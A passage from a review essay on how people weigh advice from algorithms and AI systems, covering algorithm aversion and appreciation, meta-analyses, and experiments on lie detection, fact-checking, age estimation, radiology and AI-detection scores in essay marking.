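Two papers began the modern debate and seemed to contradict each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments with about 2,400 people. In one, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers. They used application data from real past students to forecast each student's performance as a class percentile. One group first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the true results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next ten forecasts or their own. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

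Using the model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not. The same happened when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's and human forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people chose it less often than people who had never seen its results, although in one experiment that difference could have been chance.

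Participants judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the admissions experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among those who saw only the model's results. Participants' confidence in themselves averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who saw only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, since its predictions came within five percentiles only about 18% of the time and participants may have expected better. Betting on a forecaster after watching them do worse than the model is harder to defend. A reviewer who opens flagged files also repeatedly sees a machine make mistakes, and false alarms can reduce trust in a warning system in a similar way.

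In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used the judge-advisor method and found the opposite preference. In their first three experiments, everyone doing a given task got the same advice, an average of earlier participants' estimates. The researchers truthfully told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The table shows the average weight of advice in these experiments and two later ones.

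| Task | Participants | Advice from an algorithm | Advice from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting a song's place in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting whether one person would find another attractive | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guessing the weight again, with one person as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A visual estimate, with the source of the advice explained | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

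People gave the algorithm's advice between 0.10 and 0.16 more weight every time, on a scale from zero to one. Individuals varied far more. In the first experiment, the standard deviation among people who got the algorithm's advice was 0.37. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected the opposite effect, with people giving the human advice 0.14 more weight.

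The two papers are compatible because they differ in whether people had seen the algorithm make errors. Logg and colleagues never showed participants its errors. In Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, who had not seen any errors either, people preferred the model or were indifferent. People's choices also depend on the alternative to the algorithm. Logg and colleagues borrowed the airline task and had 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Much apparent distrust of machines may therefore be trust in one's own judgment. A reviewer who has already formed a view of a case is likewise choosing between the algorithm's judgment and their own.

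Experts preferred their own views more strongly than laypeople did. Logg and colleagues gave the same tasks to 70 national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals heavily discounted advice from any source. As a result, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm, though that comparison is based on only three events.

"Appreciation" is also relative, because people can favour an algorithm's advice over a person's and still give it too little weight. In the experiment with 671 people, participants learned that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and that the algorithm's drew on the estimates of 314 people. The right weight is about 0.5 for one person's estimate and close to one for the combined estimate of 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a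 weight of 0.34, which was too low by about 0.26 for the person and 0.66 for the algorithm.

### When people prefer AI

Studies have found both a preference for AI over humans and an aversion to it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) combined 442 results from 163 of these studies, with 82,078 participants. Qin and colleagues propose a "capability–personalization framework", in which people prefer AI to humans only when they think AI is more capable at the task and see no need for the decision to be tailored to an individual.

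The results fit, with an average effect of 0.27 in favour of AI where both conditions held and 0.50 in favour of humans everywhere else. These figures are values of Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual responses. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI is more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 58% of the time in the first case and about 36% in the second.

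People seem to be about as averse to AI when one condition fails as when both do. In Qin and colleagues' supplementary analyses, which left out eight outliers, the effect was −0.43 where AI seemed more capable but the task called for personal treatment, −0.47 where AI seemed less capable and the task was impersonal, and −0.36 where both conditions failed. Results varied widely between studies, though. Even where both conditions held, four in five similar studies should find effects between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find aversion.

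MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, and to resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. If so, people would accept a warning about a suspicious payment more readily than an equally strong warning about a tumour. However, many of the studies asked people how they would feel about AI treating, interviewing or serving them. A patient may want a doctor who sees them as an individual, but a radiologist reading a flag on someone else's scan is not in the patient's position. These findings may therefore predict patients' objections better than radiologists' use of the flag.

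AI did better relative to humans when studies measured attitudes rather than behaviour, when each participant saw only one source instead of both, and in countries with low unemployment. Aversion to AI was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use.

The weight of advice is a behaviour, so survey answers about trust are a poor substitute for data on what people do with a warning. Someone may say they trust an AI system and still barely move toward its estimate. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a meta-analysis of 287 results from 136 studies, gives some support to this. The simple averages for attitudes and behaviour, −0.12 and −0.17, were too close to tell apart, but after adjustment for other differences between the studies, acceptance was 0.27 lower when researchers measured behaviour.

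### Is aversion fading?

On average, studies still find a slight preference for humans, but it is weakening. Li and colleagues found an overall effect of −0.15, moving toward AI by about 0.02 a year, a rate that would close a gap of that size in seven or eight years. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer research and found an average of −0.21, with aversion close to zero in the most recent years. The change was clearest in judgments of AI's competence. Effects were also smaller in more realistic studies, which suggests that artificial experiments have exaggerated the aversion.

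The cause of these trends is unclear. People may have grown used to AI, the systems may have improved, or researchers may have begun to ask about different tasks. The reviews also differ on some details. Qin and colleagues found that AI did better when it was a physical robot, while Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots.

Newer experiments suggest that algorithm aversion depends on the stakes and on what people know about the system's progress. In the laboratory experiment in *When it really matters* (2026), people were less willing to use an algorithm that was visibly better than a human expert when the decision was especially important. Many AI warnings concern such decisions. *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) notes that most studies show participants only the latest performance of the human and the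 machine. In its experiments, with 905 participants, the preference for humans fell significantly when both the human and the machine showed improvement over time.

Researchers have also tried to reduce aversion to algorithms. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on such remedies and found a modest average effect of 0.23. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. The paper recommends further tests, particularly of telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and of framing the task as more objective.

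In this research, greater use of the algorithm counts as success, which makes sense when the algorithm is better than the person. It may be the wrong goal for a weak flag. Telling a reviewer that many colleagues found a flag useful could lead the reviewer to give it more weight, even though it is no better as evidence.

### What a single level of accuracy cannot show

Most of these studies compare a machine with a person at one level of accuracy. They can show whether people give the machine's advice more or less weight than the person's on average, but not whether people discount advice from an inaccurate machine enough.

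The weight that advice deserves depends on how accurate the judge and the adviser are. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to err in one direction, the best weight is:

deserved weight = J² ÷ (J² + A²)

Here J is the size of the judge's typical error and A is the size of the adviser's. The deserved weight is 0.5 when the two are equal, and 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.10, when the adviser's typical error is three times as large as the judge's.

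The table uses this formula to compare two imaginary people, one who gives every machine a weight of 0.40 and one who gives each machine four-fifths of the weight it deserves.

| Machine's typical error | Deserved weight | Person with a fixed weight | Person who adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times the judge's | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Equal to the judge's | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One third of the judge's | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

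In an experiment that used only the equally accurate machine, both people would show the same mild underweighting. Yet the person with the fixed weight gives a poor machine four times the weight it deserves. So evidence that people underweight good algorithms, such as that of Logg and colleagues, is not evidence that they underweight bad ones. A fixed weight would produce both underweighting of good algorithms and overweighting of bad ones, as the shaded guesses in the card studies did.

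Research on advice in general suggests that people adjust for the quality of the adviser, but not by much. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results from judge-advisor experiments with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. By the formula above, these weights would be right if the advisers' typical errors were about 1.5, 1.3 and 1.0 times the judge's own. If a "low-quality" adviser's typical error was really three times the judge's, a weight of 0.32 was about three times too high.

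These averages make it plausible that people overweighted poor advice, but they cannot show whether that happened. Bailey and colleagues sorted the advisers by how the experimenters described them, for example as novices or experts, and an adviser described as a novice may be nearly as good as the judge. The results also come from different experiments with different tasks.

The reviews of attitudes to AI are even less informative on this point. Qin and colleagues do not list the AI's accuracy among their moderators. Li and colleagues coded whether each system was reliable and found no detectable effect on acceptance. This does not prove that people ignore reliability, because the review coded it only as yes or no, compared separate studies, and measured acceptance as a preference for AI over a human. Someone could prefer a poor AI to a poor human and still give its advice almost no weight.

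The weight of advice is also a bad measure for many warnings. A flag with no number attached gives the judge nothing to move toward, and when an AI does state a probability, moving toward it can be a mistake. Suppose that 1% of cases have a problem, a reviewer who has read the file puts this case at 10%, and an AI with different evidence gives a calibrated 2%. The AI's estimate is lower than the reviewer's but twice the base rate, so its evidence points toward a problem. Combining the two estimates with the formula for independent tests gives 18%. The reviewer should therefore move away from the AI's number, which makes the correct weight of advice about −1. A reviewer who compromised at 6% would get a weight of 0.5 despite updating in the wrong direction. Logg and colleagues, following earlier research, counted weights below zero as zero and weights above one as one, so their method would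 have recorded the correct weight in this case as zero.

A study of weak warnings would therefore need to measure how much weight people give the flag as evidence instead, by asking participants for a probability before and after they see it. It would also need to vary the flag's strength from nearly useless to strong, and include one flag that carries no information, like the identical decks in the card experiment. The flag's evidence would have to be independent of what participants already know, or overlap with it by a known amount.

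The study would then have to vary the source separately from the strength, giving some participants each flag from a machine and others the same flag from a person. Both groups need the same information about the flag's accuracy. Otherwise, participants may give the machine more weight because they reasonably assume it is more accurate. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, similarly distinguishes aversion due to beliefs about ability from aversion due to disliking the choice of an algorithm as such.

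With such data, a researcher could distinguish two effects that look the same at a single level of accuracy. A machine label might multiply the weight of every flag by the same factor, or it might make people less sensitive to differences in strength, so that weak flags gain weight relative to strong ones. Only the second effect would mean that people have a particular problem with weak warnings from machines. People are at least somewhat sensitive to accuracy. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that in several experiments, people relied more on systems they had been told, or had seen, were more accurate.

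## Do people adjust for how reliable or confident the AI is?

Four experiments cover parts of what a test of weak AI warnings would need. Participants judged whether strangers were lying, whether statements were true, how old people in photographs were, and whether chest X-rays showed disease. They mostly gave the AI too little weight, but in two of the experiments they also seem to have given too much weight to AI output that was worth very little.

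### A lie detector barely better than chance

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether short personal accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident were true. Each person read ten accounts, half of them lies. A slider beside each account showed an AI lie detector's verdict, and participants answered on an identical slider. For the analysis, the researchers converted slider positions to a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true).

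The detector was fictitious, so the researchers could set its accuracy. Half of the participants learned that it was right 54% of the time, and the other half learned that it was right 89% of the time. The verdicts each group saw were right about that often. The detector's confidence had five levels, from "indecisive" (less than 10 points from the middle of the scale) to "very confident" (at least 40 points from it).

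Loconte and colleagues found that people's answers were further from a good detector's verdicts when the detector was more confident, especially when it classified an account as a lie. They had expected the opposite, and they conclude that people reject confident accusations.

Much of this result comes from the scale. Someone who ignored the detector and always answered 50 would be about 5 points away from it at its lowest confidence level and 45 points away at its highest, an increase of 40 points. In the experiment, the average distance from accusations grew by only 34 points with the 54% detector and 19 points with the 89% detector, so people's answers must have moved in the detector's direction as its confidence rose.

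The table shows people's average answers, calculated by adding the average distances to the detector's average position at each level. The last row gives the answers that the detector's accuracy justified for someone who learned nothing from the account itself. Gaps are calculated before rounding.

| Detector's confidence | 54% detector: after "lie" | After "true" | Gap | 89% detector: after "lie" | After "true" | Gap |
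|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive | 51 | 61 | 10 | 53 | 63 | 10 |
| Poorly confident | 51 | 65 | 13 | 47 | 69 | 22 |
| Moderately confident | 47 | 64 | 18 | 40 | 71 | 30 |
| Confident | 43 | 72 | 30 | 41 | 76 | 35 |
| Very confident | 45 | 72 | 28 | 31 | 80 | 49 |
| Justified by accuracy | 46 | 54 | 8 | 11 | 89 | 78 |

Answers stayed further from the AI's accusations than from its verdicts of "true", but this looks like a general readiness to believe people. At every confidence level, the midpoint between the average answer after an accusation and the average answer after a "true" verdict was between 55 and 58, not 50. That fits truth-default theory, one of the explanations Loconte and colleagues offer, in which people assume honesty until they have a reason for suspicion. People could answer this way without any special dislike of confident accusations.

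The gaps between responses to "true" and "lie" verdicts are more informative, because a general lean toward "true" cancels out. A detector that is right 54% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.54 ÷ 0.46, or 1.17. Its errors were random, and so unrelated to what participants noticed in an account, which means the same ratio was correct for everyone. The gap should have been about 8 points. Averaged over the five levels, it was 20. With the 89% detector, the gap should have been 78 points but was 29.

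In log-odds, these gaps correspond to an evidential weight of about 2.6 for the poor detector and 0.3 for the good one. People adjusted for the difference in accuracy by 9 points, when they should have adjusted by 70.

People gave the poor detector too much weight mostly because of its stated confidence. Its indecisive verdicts moved answers by 10 points, close to the right amount, but verdicts at the top two confidence levels moved them by nearly 30. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be right than an indecisive one. Participants couldn't know that, but they knew the detector was wrong almost half the time, which was reason to doubt its near-certain verdicts. They still moved their answers partway toward those verdicts. The matching sliders may have encouraged this by leading people to start from the detector's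 mark and adjust.

These weights are rough because they come from group averages and treat slider positions as probabilities, and because participants earned nothing extra for accuracy. Participants also gave no estimate before seeing the detector's verdict, although the 54% detector's verdicts were so close to random that comparing accounts with different verdicts is a fair substitute. The paper also found that the effect of confidence depended on the combination of the detector's accuracy and its verdict, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers included 120 people they had originally excluded, mostly for failing attention checks.

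The loss was clearest with the good detector. Given a random true account and a random lie, participants who had its help rated the true one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the detector alone. People who thought they were better than the detector at spotting lies departed more from its judgments. Even the group with the 89% detector rated themselves slightly better than it on average.

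### What an uncertain assessment is worth

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues avoids two of these problems. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and the AI's probabilities were calibrated, so its confidence matched how often it was right.

The analysis is based on V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x, the AI's probability that the statement is true. Someone who always copied the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so V(x) can be compared with that number at every level of AI confidence.

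| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from copying the AI | Accuracy of people who saw it, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

When the AI was uncertain, people's own knowledge and searches made them more accurate than it was. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy it, so they were giving too little weight to its more confident predictions.

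V(x) is how accurate people are when the AI shows them a probability of x. Agarwal and colleagues estimated it in a first stage with 1,501 participants, all of whom saw the AI's exact probability for every statement. They then used it to predict accuracy under untested arrangements, assuming that accuracy depends only on the probability a person sees, not on how the system arrived at it or worded it. Suppose a system sorts statements into three groups and shows only the average probability in each group (24%, 57% or 81%). The predicted accuracies for these groups are 73%, 64% and 79%, which average 73.2% when weighted by group size.

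In a second stage, new participants tried this three-level display and four other arrangements. In two of these arrangements, the AI judged the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest.

| What people saw | Who decided | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall share of true statements | People | 68.9% |
| The AI's exact probability | People | 72.3% |
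| One of three probabilities | People | 72.5% |
| The AI's exact probability, on uncertain statements | AI when confident, people otherwise | 74.9% |
| Only the average probability, on uncertain statements | AI when confident, people otherwise | 74.7% |

All of the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The least accurate prediction was for people who saw no assessments of individual statements. They did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for people.

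There was no detectable difference in performance between the three-level display and the exact probabilities. The last two rows are most relevant to weak signals. When people handled only the uncertain statements, seeing the AI's exact probabilities raised overall accuracy by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. A statistical model that optimally combined people's answers with the AI's probabilities did no better on those statements than people did. Weak assessments therefore brought almost no benefit, but there is no sign that they did harm.

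This is some evidence that people don't badly overweight weak AI signals. But accuracy is a coarse measure of belief, because overweighting lowers accuracy only when it pushes a belief to the wrong side of 50%.

In this experiment, people responded too little to the AI mostly because they trusted themselves too much, rather than because they distrusted the AI. Of the statements that participants in the first stage called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. Suppose that half of all statements are true, that a person's own evidence supports a probability of 70% for one of them, and that the AI's independent assessment is 20%. The correct combination is 37%, so the person should call the statement false. With the weights given earlier, 0.8 for the AI's assessment and 1.6 for people's own information, they arrive at 56% and call it true,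 even though they gave the AI's assessment 80% of the correct weight.

To separate the effect of overconfidence from that of underweighting the AI, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how informative participants' own evidence was. They based this estimate on the answers of people who had seen no AI assessments, then compared the whole range of those answers with the range given with the AI's help. Correcting overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the underweighting of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. The researchers did not preregister this analysis, which assumes that everyone updates by the same rule and that the AI's assessments affect the quality of people's own evidence only by changing how hard they work.

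Uncertain assessments become rarer as models improve. In the experiment, which used GPT-4o, the best arrangement left 45.5% of statements to people. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, people should decide 13.9% of statements, and that this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points over the AI alone.

### A verdict without a number

Many warnings come with no probability. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studies how people react to them. (DGP stands for data-generating process, which here is whatever produces the message.) In the experiment, 377 Americans each looked at up to 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw a message from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. This produced 60,252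 pairs of before-and-after answers. More accurate answers gave participants a better chance of winning a $6 bonus.

The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants' first answers were on the correct side of 50% for 62% of photographs, and their final answers for 66%. The AI's message was "Over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, so the likelihood ratio was 2.75 for "Over 21" and 4 for "Under 21". The table compares people's average reactions with what Bayes' rule would prescribe if the AI's evidence were independent of their own. The middle rows use the midpoint of a ten-point range of starting beliefs.

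| Average belief before | AI's message | Average belief after | Correct belief if independent | Implied evidential weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 31.8% | 6.6% | 2.9 |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 69% | 0.3 |
| About 55% | Under 21 | About 47% | 23% | 0.2 |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 77.6% | 91% | 1.8 |

On this reading, people who were almost sure the AI was wrong gave its message two or three times its proper weight, while undecided people gave it a third of its proper weight or less. Messages that agreed with a fairly firm belief had no detectable effect. People who already put the chance of "over 21" above 62% did not, on average, change their estimates after an "Over 21" message, although an independent message should have raised someone's estimate from 65% to 84%.

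The first row matters most for warnings about rare problems, because a reviewer usually starts out nearly certain that a case is clean. If reviewers react as the participants did, a modest flag could move them much too far. But reviewers may be harder to move, because a reviewer's belief of 1% may come from thousands of earlier cases. Half of the people in the photographs were over 21, so a participant's belief of 2.5% came from looking at a face, typically for about four seconds.

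The last two columns also assume that the AI's average likelihood ratio was the right one for participants to use, which nobody can check. Half of the participants knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, so there was no particular ratio that they should have used. The other half knew how often the AI was right about people over and under 21, but only on average across all the photographs. Because they could see the same face the AI was judging, they needed its error rate among photographs that looked to them like that one. If heavy make-up fools the AI as often as it fools people, its verdict on a teenager in heavy make-up adds nothing. If the AI picks up signs of age that people miss, its verdict may deserve more weight than the average ratio implies.

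Without those rates, there is no single correct answer to compare people with. Kovach and colleagues point out that some set of rates can justify any change in belief, as long as neither the old nor the new belief is exactly 0% or 100%. Participants often moved far from extreme answers, which a Bayesian who was completely certain would never do, but a 0 on a slider after a quick look may only mean "very unlikely". The fictitious lie detector did not have this problem, because its errors were random by design.

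Averages can mislead here too. Participants left 78.6% of their answers unchanged, so an average move of 29 points may not describe any individual. The same average would result if six people in ten stayed at 2.5% and the other four jumped to 76%. Most people would then have ignored the message, and the rest would have given it nearly five times its proper weight.

Participants' extreme first answers may also have been overconfident, as they were in the fact-checking experiment. Suppose that 20% of the people to whom participants gave a 2.5% chance of being over 21 really were over 21. The correct answer after an independent "Over 21" message would then be 41%, and an average answer of 31.8% would be too low. Participants would have corrected their overconfidence in response to the message, but not by enough.

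People seem to read "More likely Over 21" as a claim that the probability is at least some figure, which Kovach and colleagues estimate at 68%. If their own belief is already that high, they don't change it. If it is lower, they move 41% of the way to 68% on average. This rule predicts that someone who starts at 2.5% moves to 29% and someone who starts at 45% moves to 54%, close to the observed averages. It captured 95% of the predictable variation in the pooled data, compared with 42% for a version of Bayes' rule in which people can give too much or too little weight to their own belief and the AI's message. But the weighted Bayes' rule fitted about a third of participants better, and 8.5% never changed an answer.

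That rule doesn't include the likelihood ratio, so people who followed it would respond the same way to a bare verdict from a poor AI as to one from a good AI, unless they knew enough about the AI to change how much they updated. The verdict also didn't show how sure the AI was, since "Over 21" appeared whenever the model's score was above 50%. When Kovach and colleagues split the photographs in half by how decisive that score was, people updated in much the same way in both halves.

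Telling people the AI's accuracy barely changed the pattern, but it also had little effect on how accurate they thought the AI was, so this result doesn't settle whether people adjust for accuracy. In a survey afterwards, participants who had been given the figures estimated that the AI was right 68% of the time, compared with 67% among those who hadn't. The true figure was 76%. People who believed the AI was more accurate followed it further. For each 10 points higher they put its accuracy, they moved an extra 3.4% of the way toward the figure they took the message to mean. The average move was 34% of the way. People who were more confident in their own first answers moved less. Participants got no feedback after each photograph, so the experiment didn't test what they would have learned from experience.

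### Counting the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, last revised November 2025) measured what an AI adds when it looks at the same thing as the person. In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each X-ray, they gave the probability of various abnormalities, sometimes with an AI's probabilities in view and sometimes without. The study based the correct answers on the averaged judgments of five experienced chest specialists.

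The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its predictions moved their answers about 18% closer to the AI's. On average, however, their answers became no more accurate. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a patient did not have the abnormality, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Extra information should not make someone who combines evidence correctly less accurate, since they can always ignore it.

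To find the cause, the researchers used data from 68 radiologists who had read the same X-rays with and without the AI. They fitted this formula:

log-odds with the AI = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log-odds without the AI

A radiologist who combined the evidence perfectly would have b and d equal to one. The likelihood ratio can be calculated in two ways. The first treats the AI's prediction as a separate piece of evidence, and the second counts only what the prediction adds to what the radiologist has already seen. The first is wrong when the AI and the radiologist rely on the same features of the image, but it described the radiologists' behaviour far better. With the first method, b was 0.26 and d was 0.87. The radiologists therefore gave the AI's predictions much less weight than their own judgment, and they also treated those predictions as independent of what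 they had seen. The paper calls this second mistake signal dependence neglect. The auditor in the earlier example made the same mistake by counting one odd invoice date twice.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and that a certain shadow on the X-ray is three times as common among patients with the condition as among the rest. A radiologist who sees the shadow should raise the odds of the condition from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. An AI then flags the same X-ray only because of that shadow. A radiologist who multiplies the odds by 3 again counts the shadow twice and arrives at 9:9, or 50%, when the probability is still 25%.

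A radiologist who gives the AI a weight of only 0.26 multiplies the odds by 3^0.26, or 1.33, and arrives at 31%. This is an overreaction, because the correct response was to leave the estimate unchanged, yet the usual measure counts it as neglecting the AI.

Overlap can even reverse the meaning of a prediction. Suppose the radiologist has reached 50% and the AI predicts 30%. On its own, 30% looks like evidence of disease, because it is three times the base rate. But perhaps the AI usually predicts well above 30% when a patient has the disease and the X-ray looks this worrying. The prediction is then mildly reassuring, and the right answer might be 35%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence, with a weight of 0.26, goes up to 59%. Moving away from the AI's number was correct in the earlier example, where the AI had separate evidence, but it is a mistake here. When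 the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' average answers went up, whereas correct updating would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the radiologists' assessments by how much evidence the AI appeared to add compared with how much it really added. A negative number in the last column means the AI brought the radiologists' answers closer to the specialists' verdict.

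| AI's apparent evidence | Share of assessments | Change in distance from the specialists' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and is no stronger than what it adds | 24.7% | −11.1 points |
| Points the right way but is stronger than what it adds | 53.8% | +3.3 points |
| Points the wrong way | 21.5% | +4.3 points |

The AI helped a lot in a quarter of assessments and hindered slightly in the rest, so the three changes, weighted by their shares, average almost exactly zero.

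The evidence is stronger for the harm from uncertain predictions than for the formula. The harm remained when the researchers defined the correct diagnosis in several other ways. The formula is one interpretation of that harm, and the researchers did not preregister it. The value of b also depends on how the likelihood ratio is calculated, and b is 0.49 in a version that allows for overlap between several abnormalities.

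Uncertain AI assessments did no such damage among the fact-checkers, possibly in part because the AI's assessments overlapped little with people's own judgments. The correlation between the AI's assessments and people's unaided answers was only 0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones, so the AI mostly added evidence that people lacked. The two groups also differed in their main error, since the radiologists showed little overconfidence in their own readings. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice.

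### How underweighting and overweighting can coexist

Someone whose response varies less than the evidence does can underweight AI signals on average and still overweight the weakest ones, like the imaginary person who gave every machine the same weight. Overlapping evidence has this effect too, as a calculation with the radiologists' figures shows. If a prediction has an apparent likelihood ratio of 3 and a radiologist gives it a weight of 0.26, they will multiply the odds by 1.33, whatever the prediction adds to what they already know.

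| Likelihood ratio of what the AI really adds | Factor the radiologist uses | Evidential weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.26 |
| 1.7 | 1.33 | 0.54 |
| 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 1.33 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.33 | Undefined, since any movement is too much |

If most predictions are like those in the first two rows, a researcher who estimates a single average weight will correctly report underweighting, but that average won't show the overweighting in the last two rows.

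The shaded guesses seen in the card studies can also produce this pattern, even without overlap. The two causes need different evidence. The radiology data support the overlap explanation, but they do not show that people overweight a signal merely because it is weak, since the formula applies the same b to predictions of every strength.

The lie-detector data support the other explanation, because the detectors' errors were random and so their verdicts could overlap with people's own judgments only through the truth. The rule from the first card study predicts a weight of about 1.4 for the 54% detector and 0.7 for the 89% one. The estimated weights were 2.6 and 0.3, which differ from one in the same directions but by more. This is the only one of the four experiments that gave people AIs of different accuracy, so it is the most direct evidence that people overweight a poor AI and underweight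 a good one. However, it measured belief the least carefully, and much of the excess weight came from confidence levels that could not honestly be attached to verdicts that are right 54% of the time.

The other two experiments do not settle whether people adjust for the AI's reliability or confidence. The fact-checkers gave the AI's assessments a weight of 0.8 overall, and their accuracy on uncertain statements showed neither harm nor much benefit. The participants who judged ages saw only one AI, and its verdicts all looked equally strong. Their large moves away from near-certainty show how people react to contradiction, but not whether a weaker AI would have moved them less.

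None of the four experiments compared how people respond to the same signals when they are labeled as coming from a human instead of an AI. Kovach and colleagues made that comparison using data from an earlier experiment by Vodrahalli, Daneshjou, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), which gave laypeople identical advice labeled as coming from either a person or an AI. At each level of advice strength, people changed their beliefs by similar amounts under both labels. This result is only suggestive, but it gives no sign that an AI label makes people less sensitive to how strong the advice is.

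## How does a warning change the way people examine a case?

People often see a flag while they are still examining a case, and it can change how they examine it. It may set their first impression, lead them to look for details that confirm it, replace their own checking, or make them afraid to disagree in case it turns out to be right. A flag can therefore move a decision further than its likelihood ratio warrants, even when the person knows exactly how accurate it is. The formulas in the earlier sections don't account for this because they treat a flag as one more piece of evidence to add to the rest.

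### A detection score shown before an essay

Anchoring is the tendency of people's later judgments to move toward a number they saw early. When people respond to a flag, anchoring is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning, because a flag is usually relevant evidence. One way to distinguish them is to check whether the flag also changes judgments unrelated to it.

Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, came close to such a test. They asked 214 university teachers to mark the same Chinese course paper, written to be of medium quality. Before reading it, each teacher saw a report from an invented detector that put the paper's "AI content" at either 7% or 87%. For half of the teachers, four formulaic sentences also appeared in red, with a request for manual review.

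| Report | Rated likelihood of AI authorship | Mark out of 100 | Language (1–7) | Logical structure (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, no highlighting | 2.23 | 73.3 | 5.73 | 4.49 |
| 7%, red highlighting | 2.92 | 71.9 | 5.19 | 4.37 |
| 87%, no highlighting | 5.93 | 60.6 | 4.05 | 3.53 |
| 87%, red highlighting | 6.35 | 51.6 | 2.89 | 2.89 |

Leaving aside variation due to the highlighting, the detection score accounted for 85% of the variation in ratings of AI authorship and 75% of the variation in marks (partial η² of 0.847 and 0.745). Without highlighting, marks were 12.7 points lower with a detection score of 87% than with one of 7%, a difference of about 2.5 standard deviations. With highlighting, the difference was 20.3 points, or about 4.4 standard deviations. These effects are far larger than the average preferences for or against AI in the meta-analyses of attitudes, which were half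 a standard deviation or less.

Some of the change may be reasonable, since a teacher who knows nothing else about a detector could take 87% as evidence that AI wrote the paper and mark it down for originality. But ratings of logical structure also fell by about one point out of seven, even though the detection score has no bearing on whether the paper's sections fit together. Anchoring could explain this. So could disapproval of suspected cheating, since the ratings of originality, language and structure were so closely correlated that teachers seem to have based all three on one overall judgment.

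The design probably exaggerates the effect. Teachers saw one essay with a very prominent number and knew nothing about the student. Only 16 of them had ever used an AI detector or AI plagiarism checker. Du and colleagues also removed 18 of the original 232 responses, some for contradictory answers, such as a high mark from someone who thought the paper was very probably AI-written. Excluding contradictory responses favours the hypothesis, but there were too few to explain a gap of this size.

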